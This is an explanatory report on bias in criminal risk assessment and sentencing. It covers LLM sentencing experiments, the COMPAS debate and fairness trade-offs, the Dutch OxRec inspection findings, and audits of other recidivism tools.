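Mixtral was the only model tested on education. Defendants with a law degree received 5.32 months on average, those with a degree in economics 7.44, those with secondary technical education 7.97 and those with vocational training 6.49. Sentences did not fall steadily as education rose. The defendants' jobs and wages changed along with their education, so the model may have responded to any of the three.

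The clearest finding is that sentences varied widely for the same conduct. In the gender experiment, Mixtral gave men terms ranging from 0 to 40 months, although the indictments differed only in the name. An average gap of two months between men and women is small compared with that spread, so the randomness of the model's answer would affect a defendant's sentence more than any difference between the groups.

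### Tests on newer models

The models in all three experiments are now old. Hu and colleagues first released their paper in July 2025, and its newest model dates from January of that year. They found no relationship between a model's bias and its release date or size, but the 16 releases span only about a year, and most of the models are small or medium. DeepSeek V3 was by far the largest model of known size, with 671 billion parameters. They tested it only at a temperature of 1, where it had 11 significant results, and the probability of getting that many by chance was 0.16.

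The prompt may matter as much as the model. Hu and colleagues asked for a number without any explanation, whereas many current systems reason at length before they answer and can look up the law. The only reasoning model they tested, the DeepSeek R1 model built on Qwen, had 22 significant biases, only slightly fewer than average. But it is much smaller than current leading models, so its result is little evidence of how those would behave.

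Some 2026 research covers related decisions. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) had models predict compensation in cases from China Judgments Online. The predictions differed from the real rulings, and public opinion from social media widened the gap, often by inflating the predicted amount. These problems were worse for people in low-skilled occupations. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) tests models on a dispute over shared parenting under Czech family law.

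*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares decisions made with and without information about a person's race and gender. Adding the information changed GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 logits and Qwen2.5 7B's by 1.34. A logit is the logarithm of an answer's odds, so a rise of 3.85 logits would take a probability of 50 percent to 98 percent, and a rise of 1.34 would take it to 79 percent. If the model were already almost certain, the same change might not affect its decision. These averages ignore direction, so they resemble JudiFair's measure of inconsistency. In a separate regression, both models also systematically favoured some groups.

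*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether language models could stand in for jurors. Jurors usually decide whether a defendant is guilty and leave the prison term to a judge, so a model could be even-handed as a juror and still give unequal sentences.

There appears to be no published test of whether a model released in 2026 changes a prison term when only the defendant's background changes. Researchers could run one with *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that applies JudiFair's three measures to other models and lets users add labels. It would be useful to add a label whose versions mean the same thing in different words, such as "The defendant is a local resident" and "The defendant lives locally". Any change in the prison term would then come from the wording alone, which would give researchers a baseline for judging a 2 percent effect of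 hukou.

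## Was COMPAS biased against Black defendants?

COMPAS is a widely used American tool for predicting recidivism. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) checked its labels against later arrest records in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, denied this. The two sides used the same data but different measures of fairness, and a tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both.

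### What COMPAS asks

The main version of COMPAS uses 137 questions. ProPublica reported that defendants answer some and criminal records supply the other answers. Two questions, quoted in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, ask whether the defendant's parents were ever in jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Others cover schooling, work and crime in the neighbourhood. None asks about race, but the answers can be proxies for it. If courts have imprisoned more Black parents than white ones, a score that uses the question about parents will tend to be higher for Black defendants.

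Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula for predicting future crime includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but it keeps the specific calculations secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much a defendant's family or neighbourhood affects the score. Scores run from 1 to 10 and are labelled low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10).

Angwin and colleagues listed nine states, including Arizona, Virginia and Wisconsin, where judges received some form of risk assessment at sentencing. The scores can appear in the report on the defendant that a judge reads before sentencing. Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered this practice in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica did its audit, used COMPAS mainly to decide who could go free before trial, so the audit tested the scores and not judges' sentences.

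### ProPublica's audit

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* started with scores from the county sheriff for 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and used names and dates of birth to match them to court records up to 1 April 2016. A new arrest within two years counted as recidivism, unless it was for something like a traffic ticket or a missed court hearing. The journalists then tried to remove everyone with less than two years of data, which left 7,214 people, but this step later proved faulty. They counted medium and high scores as "higher risk".

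| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated almost half of the white defendants low risk, but just over a quarter of the Black defendants. When the journalists counted only high scores as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

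Angwin and colleagues opened their article with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped them when the child's mother ran after them. Borden had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted tools and got a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. The two cases are weak evidence about the effect of race because Borden was also 23 years younger, and age was the strongest predictor of a higher score in ProPublica's own analysis.

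That analysis used a regression to control for age, sex, earlier offences, type of charge and whether the person had a new arrest. With these controls, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk label. The figure applies to a baseline defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, a felony charge and no new arrest. His chance of a higher-risk label would be about 18 percent if he were white and 26 percent if he were Black.

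The regression is weaker evidence than the table. It leaves out most of the questions on the COMPAS questionnaire, so the effect of schooling or work could appear as an effect of race. It also sorts people into only three age bands. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* reconstructs part of the formula from public data and finds that the score is not linear in age. After allowing for this, it finds that the score does not necessarily depend on race. If Black defendants under 25 were younger on average than white defendants under 25, some of the effect of age would appear in ProPublica's regression as an effect of race. Neither the omitted questions nor the broad age bands affect the error rates in the table.

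### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, now called Equivant, argued that a fair tool's labels should mean the same thing for everyone. COMPAS came close to meeting this standard, known as predictive parity. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the journalists chose statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates. In the audit data, 51 percent of all Black defendants and 39 percent of all white defendants had a new arrest.

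The low-risk label followed the same pattern. About 35 percent of the Black defendants who received it had a new arrest, compared with 29 percent of the white defendants. If COMPAS had overestimated Black defendants' risk of arrest, their rate of new arrests would have been lower than that of white defendants with the same label, but it was slightly higher.

COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each group. In ProPublica's analysis, the defendant in a random pair who went on to reoffend had the higher score 62.3 percent of the time among Black defendants and 62.5 percent among white defendants.

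### Why the two measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that ProPublica's finding follows from Northpointe's defence when the groups' base rates differ. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of people rated high-risk who are arrested again, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. These correct labels make up a share PPV of all the high-risk labels, so for each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false labels by the (1 − p)N people who have no new arrest gives:

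FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The table compares two invented groups of 1,200 people. Both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35, and only the base rate differs.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 600 | 480 |
| Of these, labelled high risk (65%) | 390 | 312 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 650 | 520 |
| Labelled high risk, no new arrest | 260 | 208 |
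| Everyone with no new arrest | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The group with more arrests has more correct high-risk labels, and with the same PPV it must also have more false ones. It also has fewer people without a new arrest, which raises its false positive rate further.

A developer can choose where the imbalance appears but cannot remove it while keeping predictive parity. Chouldechova calculated that if Black defendants in Broward had the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants, COMPAS would have to give a low-risk label to about 70 percent of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, up from 28 percent.

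Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They ask for calibration in each group, and also that the average score of people with a new arrest, y, and of people without one, x, be the same in both groups. Under calibration, the average score in a group equals its base rate:

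(1 − p)x + py = p, and so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If y is 0.6, then x is 0.40 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.27 in a group with a base rate of 0.4. The two groups can have the same x only if the tool predicts every case perfectly, so that y is 1 and x is 0, or if their base rates are equal, because both groups then have the same equation. Even with equal base rates, a tool could satisfy the conditions without being useful, by giving everyone the base rate as their score.

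Chouldechova's equation has one further exception. If everyone labelled high risk is arrested again, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the tool misses many other people who are later arrested. No recidivism tool comes close to this. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can be approximately met only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Their proof covers any way of assigning risk, so a human judge who estimated probabilities would face the same conflict.

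### Which measure matters?

The false positive rate matters to a defendant who will not be arrested again, because it is the chance that such a defendant is labeled high-risk anyway. Predictive parity matters more to a judge, who sees the label and wants to know how likely a new arrest is.

Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates could lead to unequal sentences. If a judge gave 6 months to defendants labelled low risk and 18 months to everyone else, the average gap between Black and white defendants with no new arrest would be 12 months multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With Broward's rates, Black defendants in this group would serve about 2.6 months longer on average. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, Black defendants would serve 2.4 months longer on average than white defendants, because COMPAS labelled them low risk less often.

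Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates are a poor test of discrimination. They consider a decision fair if it holds everyone to the same threshold of risk. Two groups can face the same threshold and still have different error rates. In a hypothetical example, a court labels everyone with at least a 50 percent risk of rearrest as high risk, and its risk estimates are exact. Group A has 100 people with a 70 percent risk and 100 with a 20 percent risk, while group B has 50 and 150, respectively. In group A, 30 of the 110 people with no new arrest were labeled high risk, a false positive rate of 27 percent. In group B, 15 of 135 were, a rate of 11 percent.

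A group's false positive rate can improve when police treat the group worse. If police arrested another 100 low-risk members of group A for minor drug offences, 80 would not be arrested again. The false positive rate would fall from 27 to 16 percent, although nobody with a high-risk label would be better off.

Forcing the rates to be equal also has drawbacks. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider a court in Broward that detains everyone with at least a 25 percent risk of arrest for a violent crime. To equalise the false positive rates, it would need a threshold of 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. It would then detain a white defendant with a 20 percent risk and release a Black defendant with a 28 percent risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel print the two thresholds the other way round, but this must be a slip, because a group with too many false positives needs a higher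 threshold, and they go on to say that white defendants would face the overly strict one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, who reanalysed the COMPAS data, argue that researchers have overstated the drawbacks of fairness.

The same objection weakens Northpointe's defence. PPV is also an average over everyone above the threshold, so it can differ between groups that face the same standard, or match when they face different ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores income and credit history and scores applicants only by zip code. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. A recidivism tool that relied too heavily on neighbourhood could similarly disadvantage people with no record.

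Both sides also measured recidivism by new arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when American police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, and warns that her findings may be misleading if police catch one group more often. Among the defendants COMPAS rated higher-risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. Suppose police arrested 90 percent of the Black reoffenders, 80 percent of the white reoffenders, and nobody who had not reoffended. Then 70 percent of these Black defendants and 74 percent of these white defendants would have reoffended, and COMPAS would have been slightly too harsh on Black defendants even though the arrest figures made it look slightly lenient toward them. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting violent arrests, where they expect this problem to be smaller.

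COMPAS was therefore not clearly biased as a predictor of arrests, and the Broward data do not show whether it was biased as a predictor of crime. But even perfect crime data would not fully answer ProPublica's complaint, because Black defendants who were not rearrested were more likely than their white counterparts to have been labeled high-risk. A court that attaches a penalty to that label punishes them for other people's later arrests.

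### Is COMPAS better than a guess?

A tool that spreads its errors unequally is easier to defend if it predicts much better than the alternatives. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* summarises a 2018 experiment in which Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with people's. They recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the COMPAS data, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent.

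Dressel and Farid also built a model that used only the defendant's age and number of earlier convictions, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS. This suggests that COMPAS's questions about parents, friends, school and work may add little accuracy, even though they bring the defendant's background into the score. Dropping these questions would not resolve the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates.

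Several commentators have used the experiment to argue that risk tools are no more accurate than lay people, according to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*. This matters because American courts can exclude expert testimony that only tells jurors what they could work out for themselves. The paper also gives a reason to keep expert testimony about risk. People tend to assume that someone who was recently violent will be violent again, when most are not. The experiment is an imperfect guide to how judges would perform, because a judge has to pick out the relevant facts from a much longer file.

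### Faults in the Broward data

The most serious fault in ProPublica's data went unnoticed for three years, until Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates of people's COMPAS assessments. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of data. ProPublica removed these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. For example, someone assessed in October 2014 stayed in the data if they were arrested again that December, but was removed if they had no new arrest.

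This left 998 people in the data who should have been excluded, all of whom had a new arrest. Their inclusion raised the overall base rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The table shows the effect by race.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Higher-risk people with a new arrest (PPV) | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
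| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates don't change, because they count only people without a new arrest. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra people had scores similar to those of the others who had new arrests. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Correcting the error weakens Northpointe's a little more, because the gap in PPV grows from 4 to 6 percentage points, and most white defendants labelled higher-risk turn out to have had no new arrest. Northpointe had reanalysed the same data without noticing the error.

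The correction also makes COMPAS look less useful. In the corrected data, its labels are right 66 percent of the time, but labelling everyone low risk would be right 64 percent of the time. Accuracy is a crude measure, since labelling everyone low risk would miss every person who had a new arrest, but the comparison shows that a figure like 65 percent means little without the base rate.

Later studies that use the original data can repeat the error. A model trained on the data would overestimate everyone's risk of arrest, and any test of calibration or predictive parity would use inflated rates. Chouldechova used the uncorrected base rates of 51 and 39 percent, but her argument still holds because the corrected rates also differ. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues is unaffected because it does not depend on data.

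Other faults are harder to correct. The journalists checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that in 3.75 percent of them the COMPAS score was matched to the wrong criminal record, usually because of a misspelled name or a wrong date of birth. Such a mistake can hide a new arrest or attribute someone else's arrest to the defendant. *The Age of Secrecy* suggests that many COMPAS scores may also be miscalculated. If so, auditors of the scores cannot separate flaws in the formula from mistakes in applying it.

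Despite these problems, researchers have relied heavily on the data. Fabris, Messina and colleagues surveyed 558 fairness articles published between 2014 and mid-2021 in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), and found that COMPAS was the second most used dataset, with 81 uses. They question whether the three most popular datasets, including COMPAS, are suitable as general tests of fairness methods. A method that works on a few thousand people from one Florida county may not work on defendants elsewhere, whose base rates and records differ.

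In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a new statistical method on the COMPAS data. They found that Black men under 25 were especially likely to get a high-risk prediction, while white women were less likely than average to get one. This comparison counts only the predictions, not whether they were correct.

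## What have audits of other recidivism tools found?

ProPublica's audit compared COMPAS labels with later arrests. Auditors of other tools have also read the source code, questioned the choice of inputs and asked staff how they use the results. The Dutch probation service adopted one such tool, OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool), in 2018. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security that reached parliament in February 2026, concludes that the service had never applied the tool correctly.

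### What OxRec uses

Dutch probation officers write reports advising prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people. They had to complete OxRec for each report, and in 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year. Each report gave the estimated risk as a percentage and a label. The inspectors found OxRec's estimates mentioned in 97 published court judgments, though Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

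The Dutch version has 13 inputs.

| Type | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Offence and detention | Length of detention, current violent offence, earlier violent offence |
| Personal | Sex, age, marital status |
| Socioeconomic | Education, job, income, neighbourhood score |
| Health | Alcohol misuse, drug misuse, mental health problems |

Each answer has a weight. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and drug misuse adds 0.4117. A formula turns the total into the probability of reoffending within one or two years. For any offence, a probability below 30 percent counts as low risk and 50 percent or more counts as high. For violent offences, the thresholds are 10 and 30 percent.

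Researchers at Oxford University calculated the weights from data on 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people, using data from 2011 and 2012. In Sweden, a person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in the Netherlands. The tool also greatly overestimated reoffending there. The developers corrected this by multiplying everyone's risk by the same factor, and kept the Swedish weights.

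The definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs also differ between the Swedish data and Dutch practice. In the Swedish data, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers count volunteering and looking after children as well. A weight calculated using the Swedish definition may therefore apply to a slightly different fact in the Netherlands.

The Swedish version had two further inputs, migration background and severe mental illness such as psychosis. The probation service left out migration background to avoid discrimination, so the software gives everyone 30.75 percent of that input's weight, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. The Dutch data had no information on severe mental illness, so the tool scores everyone as not having one. People who do have one therefore get a lower risk score than the developers intended.

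### Three faults in the software

The inspectors compared the program code with the published formulas and found three faults, all present since 2018:

1. The software swapped the formulas for people who had been in detention and people who had not. This made the estimated risk too low for the first group and too high for the second.
2. It treated anyone detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained.
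3. It used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse when predicting any reoffending, although the published weight is 0.571.

The first two faults cancelled out for people detained for short periods. Someone held for three months should get the formula for detained people. The software put this person in the wrong group, but because of the swap, that group got the formula for detained people.

The probation service fixed the swap in autumn 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's letter to parliament. Unless it also corrected the six-month rule at the same time, the fix would have created a new error for people with short detentions.

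The wrong drug weight had a smaller effect. In this type of model, each factor multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by e raised to the factor's weight. Drug misuse multiplies the rate by 1.77 with the published weight and by 1.67 with the weight in the software, so the software underestimated the rate for people who misuse drugs by about 6 percent.

### How many people got the wrong label?

To estimate the effect of these problems, the inspectors simulated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did it.

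| Risk label in the Dutch software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21 percent of the combinations had the wrong label for any reoffending, and about 6 percent had the wrong label for violent reoffending. The percentages behind the labels were almost never exactly right. For any reoffending, the software underestimated the risk in 75 percent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and overestimated it in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. Many errors didn't change the label, because risks of 34 percent and 39 percent, for example, are both labeled medium.

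Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid sometimes describes the result as 21 percent of "cases", but the simulation contained no real cases. It weighted every combination of inputs equally, however rare. If severe mental illness was a yes-or-no input, half the simulated people had it, probably a far higher share than among real probation clients.

Suppose, for example, that the label is wrong for 35 percent of combinations with severe mental illness and 7 percent of those without. Averaged over all combinations, the error rate is 21 percent. But if only 5 percent of real clients have such an illness, the error rate among clients is 8.4 percent. The rate among clients could also be higher than 21 percent if the combinations with the highest error rates are common.

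The swapped formulas overestimated the risk for people who had not been in detention. If most probation clients were in this group, overestimates may have been more common in practice than in the simulation.

The 21 percent includes more than software faults. The version the inspectors treated as correct uses migration background and severe mental illness, so they counted the decision to omit these inputs as a source of error. Flawless code would still have produced some labels they counted as wrong. The government's letter attributes the whole 21 percent to faults in the implementation, which is misleading if readers take that to mean programming mistakes.

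Finally, the simulation counts a label as correct if it matches the developers' formula, whether or not the person reoffends. That formula was only moderately accurate for Dutch people, so the simulation can't show how many people OxRec misjudged.

### The warning about ethnic profiling

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling, because the neighbourhood score could be a proxy for ethnicity.

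The probation service replied that the Dutch version had no questions about ethnicity. The minister told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socioeconomic status, not by race or origin. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid points out that neither the probation service nor the minister explained why the score wouldn't be a proxy for race or origin. Over the next five years, the probation service took no steps to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination.

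The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, classifies neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an organisation can use them only if it shows that they substantially improve the predictions, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. It must also monitor the tool's quality continuously. The inspectors found that the probation service had not met these conditions. Nobody had compared OxRec's accuracy with and without neighbourhood and income.

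The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the estimated risk by only 0 to 2 percent on average. The inspectors argued that an input with so little effect is unlikely to improve the predictions substantially. A small effect can still change the label of a person near a cutoff. If a poor neighbourhood score raises someone's risk from 49 to 51 percent, the label changes from medium to high. The effect of income is unknown.

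In March 2026 the government answered questions from Coenradie, a member of parliament, about whether fear of discrimination might weaken risk assessment. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) records the government's view that distinctions based on neighbourhood score and income can be justified under strict conditions. The state secretary agreed that ignoring factors related to reoffending could make the estimates less realistic, and said the service would remove an input only if it led to unjustified distinctions.

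The inspectors also accept that the inputs could be justified, and the government's reply did not claim that the probation service had met the conditions, so the two sides disagree less than they might seem to. Whether the service could meet the conditions is still an open question, and the answer depends partly on tests it has yet to publish.

The inspectors found that OxRec used two inputs likely to disadvantage people with a migration background and lacked the required safeguards. They did not test whether the tool's errors differed by ethnicity, so their findings don't show whether people with a migration background received higher scores than their later behaviour justified.

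### Did OxRec change the officers' advice?

Officers could disagree with OxRec but had to give reasons. The software displayed its result immediately before asking for their final judgement, and Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid thought this was likely to influence them. In a training podcast, officers heard that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. They also heard that an officer who thought someone with a low-risk score was medium-risk could check whether the score was just below the limit and adjust their judgement accordingly.

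In 78 percent of cases, the officer's final judgement matched OxRec's label. This doesn't show how often the tool changed an officer's mind, because officers and OxRec both use criminal history and would often have agreed anyway. An earlier study by VU University Amsterdam found that OxRec's score and criminal history had the most influence on the final judgement, but that the score was not decisive. For violent reoffending, the score was the most important factor.

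The inspectors also interviewed five officers, who said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own estimate and that it sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some also said they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the tool. Five interviews are too few to show how common these habits are.

Nobody has measured how the faults affected the officers' advice or the sentences that followed. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid argues that this is impossible because nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have concluded from a different score. When Coenradie asked whether algorithmic estimates had demonstrably led to unjustly harsh punishment in any specific case, the government answered no and referred to this explanation, so its answer is weak evidence that no such cases occurred.

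A more limited check may still be possible if the probation service has kept the answers that officers entered. It could recalculate real clients' scores, count how many labels change, and see whether the changes fall mainly on people from particular neighbourhoods or income groups. The count would replace the 21 percent estimate with a figure for actual cases, but the effect on advice would remain unknown.

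### The pause

The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. Officers continue to assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire, and colleagues review their conclusions. The government wants to bring the tool back after the service makes all the improvements, because it believes responsible use makes advice more consistent and efficient.

Four days after the pause began, the tool's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, listed it as "in development" and stated that researchers were repeating the Dutch validation. The service has accepted all the inspectors' recommendations, which include retraining OxRec periodically and reporting on progress every six months. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers this kind of statistical tool.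 *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) examines that question.

### Three tools for sexual offences

The pause doesn't cover STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, which Dutch officers use to assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. STATIC-99R adds up points for ten facts, including age, earlier convictions, whether any victim was a stranger and whether the man has ever lived with a partner for at least two years. The other two assess factors that can change, such as hostility and social support.

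Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found no faults in the code for these tools, and none of their inputs is on the human rights institute's list of likely proxies. The inspectors therefore saw a lower risk of discrimination, but they did not compare outcomes by ethnicity for these tools either. Only STATIC-99R had been tested on Dutch offenders, with data from 1995 to 2002. That test measured how well the tool ranks people by risk, but not whether people rated high-risk reoffend at the expected rate.

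The labels are also easy to misread. STATIC-99R labels a man high-risk if his estimated probability of reoffending is at least 19.6 percent, while OxRec's threshold for any reoffending is 50 percent. The tools predict different offences, so different thresholds may be reasonable. But the software shows no percentage for STATIC-99R, and an officer or judge who sees only "high" could assume it means the same for both tools.

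### American federal tools

American researchers have concentrated on outcomes by race. Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide how closely to supervise people after a conviction. It scores criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes. In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), Skeem and Lowenkamp compared PCRA scores with later arrests for 34,794 Black and white offenders. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which developed the tool.

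The PCRA predicted arrest well for both groups, and a given score corresponded to essentially the same probability of arrest in each.

However, Black offenders scored higher on average, by 0.34 standard deviations. This gap has a larger effect at the top of the scale. If scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a cutoff that put 16 percent of white offenders in the top category would put about a quarter of Black offenders there. Longer sentences for people in that category would therefore have a disparate impact.

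Criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the difference in scores between the groups. Skeem and Lowenkamp argue that criminal history is not a proxy for race, because it helps explain why the groups' arrest rates differ. The argument is less convincing if heavier policing increased both the earlier and later arrests of Black people.

PATTERN is the federal prison system's recidivism tool. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in programmes, but those with a medium or high PATTERN risk score generally cannot use the credits to leave prison early. The tool's inputs include age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes. Men and women have separate scales, each with one version for any recidivism and one for violent recidivism.

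In *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, checked PATTERN against the records of released prisoners. The tool ranked people by risk fairly well in every racial group, but it overpredicted general recidivism for some groups of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners of the same sex. It also underpredicted violent recidivism for some minority groups. A tool can therefore overestimate a group's risk on one scale and underestimate it on another. The law requires a review every year, so the 2021 figures may not describe the current version.

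### Catalonia, and England and Wales

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. Staff rate up to 43 risk factors, and the result can influence decisions about prison leave and parole. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined the tool without the authorities' cooperation in *Automating (In)Justice* (2024), using interviews and public data on released prisoners. It reported no clear relationship between the risk factors, people's behaviour and the risk levels, and concluded that RisCanvi might be neither fair nor reliable. Auditors without official access can't check the code or the complete records, so this finding could reflect missing information or a poor tool.

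Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use two related tools. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) relies on fixed facts such as age, sex and criminal history. The Offender Assessment System (OASys) adds circumstances such as housing, employment and drug misuse. *A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System* (Ministry of Justice, 2015) tested how well the tools' predictions ranked people by their risk of reoffending. The rankings were more accurate for women than for men, and for white offenders than for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders.

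Part of such a gap can arise without any flaw in the tool, because a group that contains both very high-risk and very low-risk people is easier to rank than one whose members have similar risks. But after the researchers allowed for these differences, the tools still predicted non-violent reoffending less accurately for all ethnic minority groups, and violent reoffending less accurately for Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders. These results are for versions of the tools that are now more than ten years old.

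### What the audits tested

| Tool | Evidence examined | Finding about groups |
|---|---|---|
| OxRec | Code, inputs and use by officers | Two likely proxies for ethnicity; errors by ethnicity not tested |
| PCRA | Scores and later arrests | Same meaning for Black and white offenders, but higher average scores for Black offenders |
| PATTERN | Predicted and actual recidivism | Too high for some minority groups on the general scales, too low for some on the violent ones |
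| RisCanvi | Interviews and public data | Possibly unfair and unreliable |
| OGRS and OASys | Accuracy of rankings | Less accurate for ethnic minorities |

These findings do not show which tools are fairer, because a tool that fails one test might pass another. OxRec's inputs could be unjustified even if its errors were equal across ethnic groups. The PCRA study did not address whether a court should be allowed to count a person's employment or friends against them.

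Each method also misses certain faults. A review of OxRec's inputs would not have revealed the swapped formulas, but regularly comparing its predictions with actual reoffending might have, since people who had not been in detention would have reoffended less often than predicted. The English test of rankings would not detect a tool that added ten percentage points to the risk of every Black offender, because their order within the group would stay the same, and so would the measured accuracy for that group.

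## Do judges treat defendants more equally when they see a risk score?

Judges' sentences can be more or less biased than the risk scores they see. This depends on whether judges read the score, whether they follow it, and whether they depart from it differently for different groups.

Suppose a tool labels 50 of 100 defendants low risk in each of two groups, and the state advises judges to keep low-risk defendants out of prison. Judges follow this advice for 30 of the 50 in group A but only 20 of the 50 in group B, and they also keep 5 of the other defendants in each group out of prison. They therefore imprison 65 people from group A and 75 from group B, although the tool labelled the same number low risk in each group. A tool that wrongly labelled most of group B high risk would not affect sentences if judges never looked at it.

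### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia has the most detailed evidence on these questions. In 1994 the state lengthened sentences for violent offenders, and to free prison space it set out to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. In July 2002, courts across the state began using a risk assessment to choose which offenders to divert. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) evaluates the assessment's effects, and an earlier version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the tool in detail.

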